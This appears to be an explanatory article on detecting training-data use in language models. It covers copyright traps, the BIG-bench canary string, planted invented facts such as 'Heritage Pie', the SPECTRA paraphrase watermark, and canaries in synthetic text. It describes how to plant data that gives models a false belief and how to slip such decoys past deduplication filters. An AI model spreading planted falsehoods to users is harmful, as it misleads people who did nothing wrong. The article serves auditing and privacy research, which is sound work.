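|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Only long traps repeated many times worked even moderately well. The average book had about 98,000 tokens, so a thousand copies of a 100-token trap would roughly double its length, which is impractical in print. But a website can hide the copies from readers, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler picks up a trap from an invisible part of a page.

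Traps with more unusual text were easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for those with the lowest perplexity to about 0.8 for those with the highest.

An AUC of 0.75 is too low to accuse a company based on one book. Suppose the scores of planted and unplanted traps follow bell curves of equal width, and a publisher will accept a 1% risk of a false accusation. A single trap would then expose about 8% of the companies that had used the book. But publishers usually have many books, and if a company trained on 25 of them, each with its own trap, the combined scores would expose it about 99% of the time, provided the traps succeed or fail independently. With 100 copies of each trap, the publisher would need about 100 books for the same result.

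Traps also solve a problem that makes ordinary membership inference hard to defend, in court or elsewhere. A model may predict a news article well because it trained on that article, or because it trained on others about the same event. The publisher of a trap can write a thousand similar passages, publish one chosen at random, and keep the rest private. If the model did not train on the published passage, the chance that it predicts that passage best of the thousand is one in a thousand. Exposure relies on the same reasoning.

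The traps can be weakened by removing their repeated copies. Companies commonly remove duplicate documents from their training data, which doesn't affect the traps, but some also remove repeated passages within documents. Meeus and colleagues argue that removing these passages is expensive and can harm the model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes varying the copies slightly so that a search for exact repeats misses them. A publisher also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Without them, the publisher would have to judge from what the model writes.

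### The BIG-bench string

Some canaries are meant to help developers filter training data. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models published in 2022, has a unique string of hexadecimal characters in its test files, and developers are supposed to leave any document that contains the string out of their training data. A model that has trained on the questions and answers can score well without having the skill being tested. Other tests have since adopted the same string, as have some blog posts about testing.

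Several models can recite the canary string. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), it was reproduced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 that hasn't been trained to be a helpful assistant. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025, can recite it too.

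A model that recites the string without searching the web has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. Memorising a long random string usually takes repetition, so there were probably many such pages, but they need not have been the tests. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the string also appears in other people's ordinary posts. It therefore no longer meets one of the four conditions, that it exist only where its owners put it. The evidence against GPT-4-base was stronger because it also reproduced large parts of the code for at least four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks that somebody tried.

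Google's case shows how a model can learn the string even when its developer tries to exclude tests from the training data. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company searches for the contents of the tests instead of filtering by the string. In principle, this catches a test question copied onto a page without the string. But *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* gives examples of what it might miss, such as tests that Google didn't think of, or ornithologists discussing the answer to a test question about hummingbirds. Using both filters would be safer than using either alone.

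Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that it had removed documents containing the string. The company also found that unusual formatting had let some test documents through its filters. A page that breaks the string across two lines might also get through, although nobody has shown that this happened.

The same report gives better evidence of contamination than the string. Working on a problem from a well-known American mathematics competition, the model arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had to add its numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which was the correct answer to the problem but did not follow from its working. Anthropic then found reworded competition questions and their solutions in the training data.

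A model's failure to recite the string is weak evidence that it didn't train on the tests. A developer may have deleted the string and kept the tests, or trained on reworded questions that never had it. The model may also have seen the string too few times to memorise it.

### Memorised strings and absorbed facts

All these tests assume that a model can only learn a random string by memorising it. No rule predicts the digits of 281265017, so if the model favours them, it must have stored them. This makes the result easy to interpret, but a canary measures memorisation, so it is little help in testing for ordinary facts that a model has absorbed and can put in its own words.

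Suppose a company trains a model on its staff's emails, and 200 of them mention in different words that the Leeds factory will close. The company also plants random canaries, one copy of each, and finds that their exposure is close to 1. It can reasonably expect that the model won't quote any of those emails. But the model may well tell a customer who asks about Leeds that the factory is closing, because all 200 emails train it on that fact. Planting each canary 200 times wouldn't test for this either, because repeating one sentence doesn't teach a model the same thing as stating a fact in 200 different ways.

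Auditors reply that they choose extreme cases deliberately. Carlini and colleagues recommend canaries very unlike the rest of the data to approximate the worst case, and more typical ones to learn about the average. If a model doesn't memorise a strange string, it is unlikely to memorise an ordinary sentence that occurs as often. The copyright traps support this, since the strangest were the easiest to detect.

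Random strings are a good test of whether a model will quote secrets that look random themselves. A bank that wants to know whether its model will recite account numbers, for example, should plant random numbers. But fine-tuning results show that a random code isn't automatically the worst case, because the same code can go from unmemorised to fully memorised when it no longer appears in the question.

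The reply doesn't help with facts, because a random string isn't an extreme example of a fact: it has no meaning that other sentences could reinforce. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that codes may be reasonable stand-ins for social security numbers or addresses, but consider it a bigger leap to assume that abstract facts about a person behave the same way. To find out whether a model has learned that the Ostrey lighthouse has 212 steps, a tester would have to plant that fact, preferably in several wordings, and then ask about it in words that none of the planted sentences used.

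## Invented facts planted in training data

In March 2025, Cui, Wei and colleagues put hundreds of documents about an invented dessert, Heritage Pie, into a model's training data (*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*). The documents, each worded differently, described the pie as a traditional dessert from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya. The researchers then tested whether the model had learned where the pie comes from. They call the decoy a data watermark, meaning a mark in a text that its owner can later detect in a model trained on that text.

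The owner can reword these documents as much as they like, unlike a random string, because the signal is the claim they make. One page might call the pie Argentina's favourite dessert, while another says that bakers in Buenos Aires have made it since the 19th century, and a model can learn the same fact from both. This variation makes the decoy harder to find and remove.

Cui and colleagues made the decoy in three steps:

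1. They picked a category, such as food, clothing or buildings, and had a language model invent a name for something in it.
2. They chose several details to specify, which for the pie were its country, meat, vegetable and fruit. The language model listed about 50 real possibilities for each, and the researchers drew one at random.
3. They had a second language model write documents that contained the chosen details.

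### Comparing the fact with altered versions

The test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. (It is the logarithm of perplexity, so a low loss means that the model found the text unsurprising.) The researchers calculated the loss on the planted fact and on 1,000 altered versions, in which the pie came from France, say, and contained turkey. They then worked out a z-score:

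z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the altered versions) / standard deviation of the losses on the altered versions

Suppose the altered versions have an average loss of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the planted fact has a loss of 2.6, z is (2.6 − 3.0) / 0.2 = −2. This means the model predicts the planted fact better than nearly all the altered versions.

The losses on the altered versions roughly followed a bell curve, and only about one value in twenty on such a curve falls below −1.7. Cui and colleagues therefore counted any score below −1.7 as significant. An owner who doesn't want to rely on the bell curve can rank the versions instead, as in the exposure test for random strings.

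Both methods depend on the random draw in the second step. A model may associate pies with some countries more than others for ordinary reasons, so if the owner picks the most natural recipe, a model that was never trained on it may still rank it above nearly all the alternatives. If the draw is random, this will happen only about as often as the calculation allows. An owner who expects a dispute should keep a dated record of the lists and the draw. Otherwise the other side can say that he chose the details after seeing which ones the model ranked highest.

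### How many documents it took

Most of the tests used models with 160 million parameters, which the researchers trained from scratch on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus the decoys. With at least 256 decoy documents, less than 0.1% of the training data, the result was significant at every document length they tried. Longer documents needed fewer copies. Facts with more details gave a stronger signal, and it made little difference whether the decoys were separate documents or passages inside existing ones.

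More varied wording weakened the signal. The researchers compared exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, separately written documents, and documents in different styles, such as news reports and forum threads. Exact copies gave the strongest signal and the mixed styles the weakest, though the gap narrowed as the number of documents grew. The signal also weakened when the researchers kept the number of decoys the same and increased the ordinary text to as much as a billion tokens.

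This makes it hard to say how many documents an owner would need for a commercial model. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many as in the main tests. If the decoys had to make up the same share of the data, the owner would need 38 million of them.

That estimate is almost certainly too high, because larger models need less repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and planted invented biographies among other texts. When 100 billion tokens included sixteen copies of a biography, the larger model nearly always got a missing detail right if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name, and training on 500 billion tokens weakened its memory of the same texts. An owner can't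 estimate from these results how likely a decoy is to surface in a given commercial model, so he learns little if it doesn't surface.

### Three filters

Cui and colleagues also tested whether three filters would remove the decoys from a sample of ten million tokens. They compared 25 Heritage Pie documents with ten copies of a random string and 25 copies of an ordinary passage.

| Filter | Random string | Repeated passage | Heritage Pie |
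|---|---|---|---|
| Removes long passages that occur more than once | Missed | Caught about half the copies | Missed |
| Removes documents that are nearly the same | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Looks for phrases with unusual frequency or loss | Caught | Caught | Missed |

The longest phrase shared by the Heritage Pie documents was "The Heritage Pie is a", which occurred five times and was far too short and too rare for the first filter to catch. The random string also passed that filter because it was only ten characters long. The third filter was meant to imitate a company deliberately looking for decoys. It caught the random string by its high loss and the repeated passage by its recurring phrases, but the phrases about the pie looked like the rest of the training data.

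This is good evidence that the decoy would survive routine cleaning, but weaker evidence that it would survive a determined opponent. The third filter looked at runs of five, ten and twenty tokens, whereas the decoy's obvious weakness is a two-word name that appears in every document. Anyone who recognises one page as a decoy can search for "Heritage Pie" and delete the rest. Finding the first page is harder. A company could discard every name that occurs on only one website, but it would also lose accurate information about village bakeries, local bands and much else.

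### Asking the model

An outsider who can't see a model's probabilities can still test for the decoy by asking the model questions. Cui and colleagues tried this with OLMo-7B, which had already been trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. They trained it further on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie, and obtained a z-score of −5.4. When they then fine-tuned it on general-knowledge questions to see whether learning a new task would erase the decoy, the score weakened only to −4.6.

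The researchers asked the fine-tuned model a question about each detail 100 times. On average, 76.5% of the answers contained the right country or ingredient. When they scored the same answers against randomly chosen details, accuracy was much lower, giving the real result a z-score of 15.8.

Taken literally, that score would make an accidental match almost impossible, but the design can't support odds that extreme. Four details with 50 possibilities each give 50⁴ = 6.25 million possible recipes, so the chance of drawing the one that a model that never saw the planted data happened to favour can't be less than about one in six million, which is still low enough for the test. Asking each question 100 times doesn't lower that limit, because a model that tends to guess Argentina will guess it every time.

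The conditions also made the model more likely to remember the decoy. The documents made up roughly half a percent of the extra training text, and they came at the end of a long training run. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model didn't remember texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but remembered more than usual when the texts were inserted only in the last quarter. Commercial developers also fine-tune their models for far longer than one pass through a set of quiz questions.

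Multiple-choice questions are simpler to score. Suppose a publisher plants ten invented facts and asks a model one question about each, with four possible answers. A model that guesses has a 25% chance on each question. The chance that it gets at least six right is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. The sum is about 0.02.

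| Right answers out of ten | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 22% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 6 | 2% |
| 7 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.04% |

Six out of ten is suggestive but not enough for an accusation. A publisher who tests 50 innocent models should expect one of them to score that high by guessing. If he initially put the chance that a company had used his pages at 5%, and a model trained on them would get at least six right 80% of the time, then a score of six or more raises that chance to about 68%. A longer test gives much stronger evidence, because the chance of guessing at least 12 out of 20 correctly is about 0.1%.

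A wrong answer may only mean that the publisher asked in the wrong way. Wei and colleagues gave each of their invented people a long random identification code. Their models could produce a person's code when the prompt contained the rest of that person's biography, but not when it contained only the name.

### Lucky guesses

A plausible fact escapes filters because it resembles ordinary text, but this also makes it easier to guess. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, but only about 50 countries that anyone would list as the origin of a pie. An owner can offset much of this weakness by combining several details, as Cui and colleagues did with pheasant, okra and papaya, ordinary foods that nobody would expect to find together in a dessert.

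The 25% in the calculation above also assumes that a model that is guessing is no more likely to pick the right answer than any of the wrong ones. If the invented facts are so plausible that an innocent model gets 40% of them right, its chance of scoring at least six out of ten rises from 2% to 17%. In the study by Wei and colleagues, for example, models that had never trained on the biographies could often guess a person's nationality from the name.

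In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove guessable questions in advance. GPT-4o invented events, wrote documents about them in several styles, and composed questions. The researchers then had the same model answer each question without the documents, and discarded the questions it could answer. Smaller models trained on the documents alone got better at four-option versions of the remaining questions.

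But the models also improved nearly as much on questions about events they had never read about. Kirchenbauer and colleagues couldn't separate what the models had learned about particular events from what they had learned about the style of GPT-4o's inventions. Perhaps its invented towns, prizes and professors resemble each other, so a model that reads about some of them can guess the rest.

The result weakens such questions as evidence. A company's model might beat 25% on facts it never saw because it was trained on other fiction by the same language model. One remedy, as with copyright traps, is to hold back a randomly chosen set of similar facts and ask about both sets. If the model gets seven of the ten published facts right and six of the ten private ones, the difference is too small to support the publisher's claim. Another remedy is to write four equally plausible versions of each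 fact and publish one at random, so that familiarity with the style can't help a model identify the published version.

### Innocent copies

Neither remedy helps if other websites repeat the fact. Suppose a food blogger copies Heritage Pie from a publisher's site into a list of unusual desserts, and a travel site copies it from the blog. A company that has never used the publisher's pages may train on the blog and the travel site, and its model will still pass the test. The publisher can conclude that the model learned the fact somewhere, but not that the company trained on his pages.

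The BIG-bench string has the same problem, but it is worse for an invented fact because people can restate the fact in their own words. This is usually legal, since copyright generally covers how a fact is expressed and not the fact itself. A publisher should search the web for the decoy regularly and note when the first copy appears. A model that repeats the decoy is much better evidence if its training ended before then. The publisher can also set a canary trap by naming a different country in each licensee's copy.

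### Reworded copies can add up

The difference between memorising a text and learning a fact is less clear than the contrast between random strings and Heritage Pie suggests. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) worked with copyright traps, the near-nonsense passages that earlier tests had repeated word for word. They planted ten copies of each 100-token trap in books, replacing some tokens in nine of the copies, differently each time. They then checked whether a model trained on the books recognised the original version.

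| What the model trained on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

The altered copies clearly contributed even when a third of their tokens were replaced. Replacing four evenly spaced tokens was also enough to hide the traps from the usual search for repeated runs of 50 tokens.

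*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, a longer study by the same researchers published in January 2026, measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation compared with an exact one. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy in four models. With half replaced, it still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

Paraphrases counted for surprisingly little. Those by GPT-4o counted for 0.34 of an exact copy, and those by a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, for only 0.13. GPT-4o's paraphrases also kept more phrases from the original. Copies with 15 of their 100 tokens replaced at random counted for 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements spoil the meaning. The researchers concluded that this kind of memory depends mostly on shared words and only slightly on shared meaning.

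Some of what looks like knowledge of Heritage Pie may therefore be memorised phrases. If many of the documents say "dessert from Argentina" shortly after the pie's name, a model can learn to predict "Argentina" there without learning anything it could use elsewhere. The loss test can't distinguish the two, because it uses a fixed sentence that may resemble sentences in the documents. A question worded differently from the documents distinguishes them better.

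In Mosaic Memory, Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model recognised one exact passage. A paraphrase can teach a fact without making the original wording much more predictable, so their results don't show that models fail to learn facts from paraphrases. They also point out that their models were small and that larger ones, trained from scratch, might rely more on meaning.

Other experiments suggest that varied wording can help with facts. When Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of their biographies with paraphrases, the eight-billion-parameter model got better at answering from the name alone, at least for the biographies that appeared most often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models learned least from tidy lists of the invented facts and more from documents in several styles. But Cui and colleagues found that variety weakened the signal, though they measured loss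 on a fixed sentence in a much smaller model. An owner who plans to ask the model questions should probably vary the wording. If he can measure loss, he has a reason to repeat the same wording, as long as the filters don't remove the copies.

The same effect can expose real secrets. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of colleagues on a confidential project who ask a chatbot to improve an email, rewrite some slides and draft talking points. If the developer trains on those conversations, a search for exact repeats will find none, but the model can still learn the secret from the fragments they share. Such near-copies are common. In a public training dataset whose creators had already removed duplicate documents, passages with 1,000 exact copies also had more than 20,000 altered ones, some with up to half of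 the text changed.

### A signal in the choice of paraphrase

An owner can also mark a text without inventing anything. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SPECTRA, in which the owner paraphrases the text before publishing it, and the choice of one paraphrase over others is the signal. In Clancy's canary trap, by contrast, paraphrasing destroys the marks.

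SPECTRA uses a large language model to write ten paraphrases of each document. A second model, which has not trained on any of them, scores each paraphrase and the original. The score measures how well this model predicts the 20% of tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability. SPECTRA then picks a paraphrase that scores about the same as the original. The owner publishes that paraphrase and keeps the original private.

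Training on the published version of a document should make that version easier for a model to predict, and should help less with the private original. To test a suspect model, the owner uses it to score both versions of every document, then compares the gap between the scores with the gap under the second model. A difference on one document means little, but a consistent difference across hundreds is strong evidence that the suspect model was trained on the published versions.

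Shetty and colleagues tried this on a model with 410 million parameters, which they trained on the paraphrases and five billion tokens of other text. Three of the collections contained 500 short passages each, and the fourth contained 216. The table gives the p-values, which are supposed to be the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the paraphrases.

| Collection | Trained on the paraphrases | Not trained on them |
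|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| Hacker News, a discussion site | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 |
| Other research papers | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

The researchers accuse a model only if the p-value is below 0.0001, and this threshold gives the right result in all eight cases. If they had picked the paraphrases at random, they would have falsely accused a model over the Wikipedia passages.

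The last column is still a reason for caution. They also tested five other models that couldn't have trained on the research papers, which makes nine innocent results in total. Six of the nine p-values are below 0.05, when an accurate test would give fewer than one on average. The nine results aren't independent, since six of them use the same papers. The p-values are probably low because the second model is an imperfect stand-in for the suspect model before training, so the two differ a little even when the suspect is innocent. The strict threshold allows for this, but a p-value of 0.0001 from SPECTRA doesn't mean only one innocent model in 10,000 would fail.

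In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) avoid this difficulty by picking pairs of common words at random. They edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often, then look for the same pairs in what a model writes. A model that never trained on the dataset has no information about which pairs they picked, so they can calculate the chance of a false accusation without assuming anything about how the model works. Choosing the country for Heritage Pie at random gives the same protection.

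SPECTRA needs the suspect model's probabilities, which the question test does not. Rewording the training data would also probably erase SPECTRA's signal, while the claim that a pie comes from Argentina would survive. SPECTRA's advantage is that it is supposed to leave the text's content unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed. One Wikipedia passage says that a Welsh rugby international also captained Newport Hockey Club in its first season. In the published paraphrase, he "led Newport Hockey Club to success", which the original doesn't say.

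### The cost of a published falsehood

The falsehood in Heritage Pie is deliberate. A model trained on the documents is similar to Sun Tzŭ's doomed spy, because it passes on a false report as if it were true. But the report goes to ordinary users, who have not harmed the owner. For example, someone who asks about traditional Argentine desserts may get a recipe that includes pheasant.

Cui and colleagues reply that an owner can hide the decoys on a web page so that ordinary visitors never see them, and any damage to data quality would then affect only those who collect the text without permission. This protects the publisher's own readers, provided that the hiding works for everyone, including blind visitors who use screen readers. But the model's users could still be misled, and they have no way of knowing what the company collected or whether it had permission. They may also publish the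 model's false answers on the open web, where other companies can collect them innocently.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Very few people will ask about Heritage Pie, and a wrong answer would do them little harm. But the categories that Cui and colleagues list for future decoys include medical instruments, intoxicants, weapons and law. They checked 200 of their generated documents and found nothing harmful, but that doesn't show that an invented surgical device would be harmless. An owner can reduce the risk by inventing something trivial and leaving out real people, places and products. Many publishers couldn't accept even a trivial invention, because medical journals and encyclopedias, for example, depend on readers' trust that they don't make things up. Huang and colleagues also note that invented facts are unsuitable for test questions, where the content has to stay correct.

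One possible compromise is to state on each page that the pie is fictional. A model trained on these pages might tell users that Heritage Pie is an invented dish, supposedly from Argentina, which would reveal the training without misleading anyone. But the label would also give a company that wants to remove decoys an easy phrase to search for.

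## Planted text that must be detected in what a model writes

A hospital that wants to share patient notes with researchers may decide that the notes are too private. It could instead fine-tune a language model on them, have the model write thousands of similar notes about patients who don't exist, and share this synthetic data. The hospital doesn't share the model, so an outsider can't query it or see its probabilities and can examine only the text.

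In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) investigated whether one could tell from a model's ordinary output what it had trained on. They planted canaries in the training data and looked for signs of them in the text the model wrote.

### A thousand canaries and five models

The researchers used film reviews and news articles in place of private records. Each review had a label, positive or negative, and each article was labelled with one of four subjects. The main test had four steps:

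1. They prepared 1,000 canaries, most of them 50 words long, and included each one in the training data with a probability of one half. They usually added 12 or 16 copies of each canary they included.
2. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the canaries and either about 43,000 sentences from film reviews or 120,000 news articles.
3. They had the model write as many new texts as there were originals, using prompts such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:".
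4. They scored every canary by how strongly the generated text suggested that the model had trained on it, and calculated how well the scores separated the planted canaries from the others. This is a form of membership inference.

The generated text looks harmless. Meeus and colleagues give examples of a real review, which describes "two guys who desperately want to be quentin tarantino when they grow up", and a generated one, which praises "one of the most enjoyable romantic comedies of the year". A reader would not suspect that the second held information about particular training records.

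As with copyright traps, some canaries score high whatever the model trained on. To correct for this, the researchers trained four comparison models on the same data, planted each canary in two of them, and divided the canary's score by its average score in text from these models.

An outsider could rarely do this, because it takes the private records, the training settings, and the prompt that produced the synthetic data. Meeus and colleagues deliberately gave the tester all three to find out how much could leak in a bad case. The hospital in the example has all three, so the method suits an owner who checks his own data before releasing it.

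### Two ways to look for a trace

The first method is to count which words follow which in the generated text, and use the counts to estimate how likely the canary is. Suppose the canary is "the plot drowns in marmalade", and the model under test writes only three reviews:

- the plot drowns in sentiment
- the film drowns in music
- the plot is thin

A comparison model that never saw the canary writes the same reviews, except that it has "ends" wherever the first model has "drowns". Both collections contain nine different words. The estimated chance that the word b follows the word a is

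(number of times b follows a + 1) / (number of times any word follows a + 9).

Adding 1 prevents a pair that never occurs from reducing the whole result to zero. The 9 is the number of different words.

| Pair in the canary | Model under test | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| the plot | 3/12 | 3/12 |
| plot drowns | 2/11 | 1/11 |
| drowns in | 3/11 | 1/9 |
| in marmalade | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| All four multiplied | 1 in 887 | 1 in 4,356 |

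The canary is about five times as likely based on the first collection as on the second, although neither mentions marmalade. This could easily be an accident with three reviews, but small differences in the counts start to become meaningful with tens of thousands.

The second method averages the similarity between the canary and the generated texts that most resemble it. Meeus and colleagues used the 25 closest texts. They measured similarity in two ways, by the share of words that two texts have in common and by comparing lists of numbers that represent the texts' meaning. In the example, "the plot drowns in sentiment" and the canary share four of the six words that appear in either text, a word similarity of 0.67. The comparison model's "the plot ends in sentiment" shares three of seven, or 0.43.

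### What the generated text gave away

The table shows the AUC for two kinds of canary, each planted 12 times. The ordinary ones were real reviews or articles that the researchers had set aside. A language model wrote the strange ones, which had a perplexity of about 250.

| Canaries | With access to the model | Word pairs | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
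| Film reviews, strange | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| News, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| News, strange | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

So generated text does leak information about the training data, though far less than the model itself would. The researchers also report an AUC of 0.77 for a third collection, of sentence pairs. That figure is less useful because the canaries had their own invented label, "canary", and the generated data included texts that the model wrote under this label. A real release would not include such texts. When the strange canaries in that collection had normal labels, the AUC was only 0.53, although ordinary canaries reached 0.72.

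Word pairs worked best in every row, which suggests that the model rarely writes anything resembling a whole canary. Counts from a related test on film reviews support this. Each model produced about 685,000 words. On average, 29.6 of the word pairs in a 50-word canary appeared in the text if the model had trained on that canary, compared with 28.0 if it hadn't. For four-word runs the averages were 4.9 and 4.1, and eight-word runs almost never appeared in either case. An owner who searched the text for his whole canary would almost certainly find nothing. He would find some two-word and four-word pieces of it, but nearly as many would appear if the model had never trained on it.

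A tester can learn little about any single canary from such a faint signal. If the tester accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm, the word-pair test identifies about 10% of the ordinary film reviews that the researchers planted. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that a model trained on his text. An alarm raises this to about 35%, but the absence of an alarm lowers it only to about 4.5%. A hospital that plants 500 canaries in its own data can learn much more, because it wants to know how much leaks on average across all of them.

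When the researchers generated up to eight times as much text, the word-pair method improved, but the similarity methods gained little. So an owner who keeps publishing text from the same model keeps adding to the evidence.

### Eight times as many copies

Meeus and colleagues varied the number of copies of a canary to compare detection from generated text with detection using access to the model. For film reviews, 16 copies were about as detectable from the text as two were with model access, or as one if the tester would accept only very few false alarms. For news, 16 copies were equivalent to between one and two. A canary thus needed roughly 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable from the text as with model access.

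Most real patients' notes appear only once. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tests real records that appear once, and warns that its results can't be compared directly with those for canaries that appear 12 to 16 times. The benchmark *SynBench* (2025) uses word sequences to look for unusual real records, which are probably more exposed than typical ones. Repeating a canary makes the leak large enough to study, but the resulting AUC doesn't estimate the risk to a patient whose notes appear once.

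### Why stranger canaries leave fewer traces

Canaries with high perplexity are the easiest to detect when the tester can see the model's probabilities. This was true of copyright traps, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed it by planting canaries with perplexities from 10 to 100,000, the level of random tokens. When they used the model's probabilities, the AUC rose steadily with perplexity. When they used only the generated text, the AUC rose at first, then fell until the test was no better than guessing, even though they had planted 16 copies of each canary for this test and only four for the other.

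This is because a model writes one word at a time, choosing each based on the words before it. Suppose the canary is "Zinc ottoman hence the quarrelling teaspoon", and the model has memorised it well enough that it would almost certainly complete the phrase after "Zinc ottoman". A request for a positive film review will still rarely lead it to write those first two words. The researchers also used a common setting that restricts the model to the most probable next words that together make up 95% of the probability, so a sufficiently unlikely opening word is never chosen.

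A tester with access to the model doesn't have this problem, because he can type "Zinc ottoman" himself or check the probability the model assigns to the whole phrase. A model may therefore have memorized a decoy well even if its everyday output shows no sign of it.

Even among canaries of the same perplexity, scores from the model correlated only weakly with scores from its text (0.20 for film reviews and 0.23 for news, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some canaries that were hard to detect in the model were easy to detect in its text, and for others the reverse was true.

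### An ordinary opening and a strange ending

Meeus and colleagues concluded that a canary for this purpose needs an ordinary opening, so that the model will sometimes begin to write it, and something unusual later on for the model to memorise. Such a canary might start "A warm and often funny film with fine performances from", and continue "umbrellas that negotiate Tuesday beneath the violins".

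Each canary began with the first 10, 20 or 30 words of a real text, and a language model wrote the rest, with a setting that made it choose unlikely words more often. Only canaries with an overall perplexity close to 31 were kept, so a longer ordinary opening needed a stranger ending. The table gives the AUC from word pairs, with 16 copies of each canary.

| Ordinary opening | Film reviews | News |
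|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 words | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 20 words | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 30 words | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The whole text | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Mixed canaries gave the best result in each column, as the researchers had predicted, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With about 500 canaries planted and 500 left out, luck can shift an AUC by about 0.03 in either direction. The improvement from 0.67 to 0.76 for film reviews is too large to be luck. However, the advantage of mixed canaries over completely ordinary ones could be luck, as could most of the variation for news, where a ten-word opening did worse than none. The comparison with completely ordinary film reviews is also uneven, because those had 30 words and the other canaries had 50.

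Mixed canaries did no better when the tester accepted only a 1% risk of a false alarm. For film reviews, the test identified 10% of the completely ordinary canaries and at most 7% of the mixed ones. For news, it identified 9% of the canaries with no ordinary opening and at most 7% of the mixed ones. These figures are rough because 1% of 500 is only five canaries. The reasoning behind the mixed design is good, but an owner who plants real sentences may do about as well.

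### A better detector finds stranger text

The detector was part of the difficulty with strange canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at Google on Enron emails, with a 12-billion-parameter version of the company's Gemma 3 model. To find traces of the canaries, they fine-tuned another copy of Gemma on 100,000 generated emails and checked which canaries it predicted unusually well.

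They also had Gemma write new canaries at different temperatures, which control how readily a model picks unlikely words. At 0.8 the canaries were believable office emails about propane deliveries. At 2.0 they began sensibly but soon drifted into phrases like "sinking ships next to Five Finger wharf boggling substantial tipping queues". At 3.0 they were mostly fragments in a mixture of languages.

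The table shows how many of the planted canaries each detector identified at a 1% risk of a false alarm. There were ten copies of each canary, and guessing would identify 1%.

| Canaries | Word pairs | Model trained on the generated emails |
|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 1.4% | 12% |
| Mixed canaries | 1.8% | 17% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 33% |
| Temperature 3.0 | 1.5% | 24% |
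| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2% |

Counting word pairs hardly beat guessing here, though Mitchell and colleagues made the test harder by leaving out the comparison models. They also detected canaries that a human reader would take for gibberish. These canaries had left a trace in the generated emails that counting word pairs missed.

Random tokens still did worst. One reason may be that even at a temperature of 3.0, Gemma chose each word based on the previous ones, so the gibberish kept some pattern that another copy of Gemma could pick up. But the model had also memorised the random tokens less well, unless there were 30 copies of them. Their absence from the output is therefore partly due to weaker memorisation, and not only to the model never starting to write them.

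This last finding conflicts with the rule that models memorise stranger text better. Both groups used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In tests on a smaller Gemma, Mitchell and colleagues found that the fewer parameters they added, the more ordinary the best-memorised canaries were. When they trained all the model's parameters instead, it memorised even random tokens almost perfectly from ten copies. Meeus and colleagues also added few parameters, yet they found random tokens the easiest to detect in the model. The two groups used different models, data and scores, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

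Even with the better detector, testing the fine-tuned model directly revealed much more than testing its output. With three copies of each canary, the detector identified less than 3% of any kind. Ten copies gave better results but took up 6.4% of the training data, more than most companies would want to fill with invented emails.

### Matches that happen by accident

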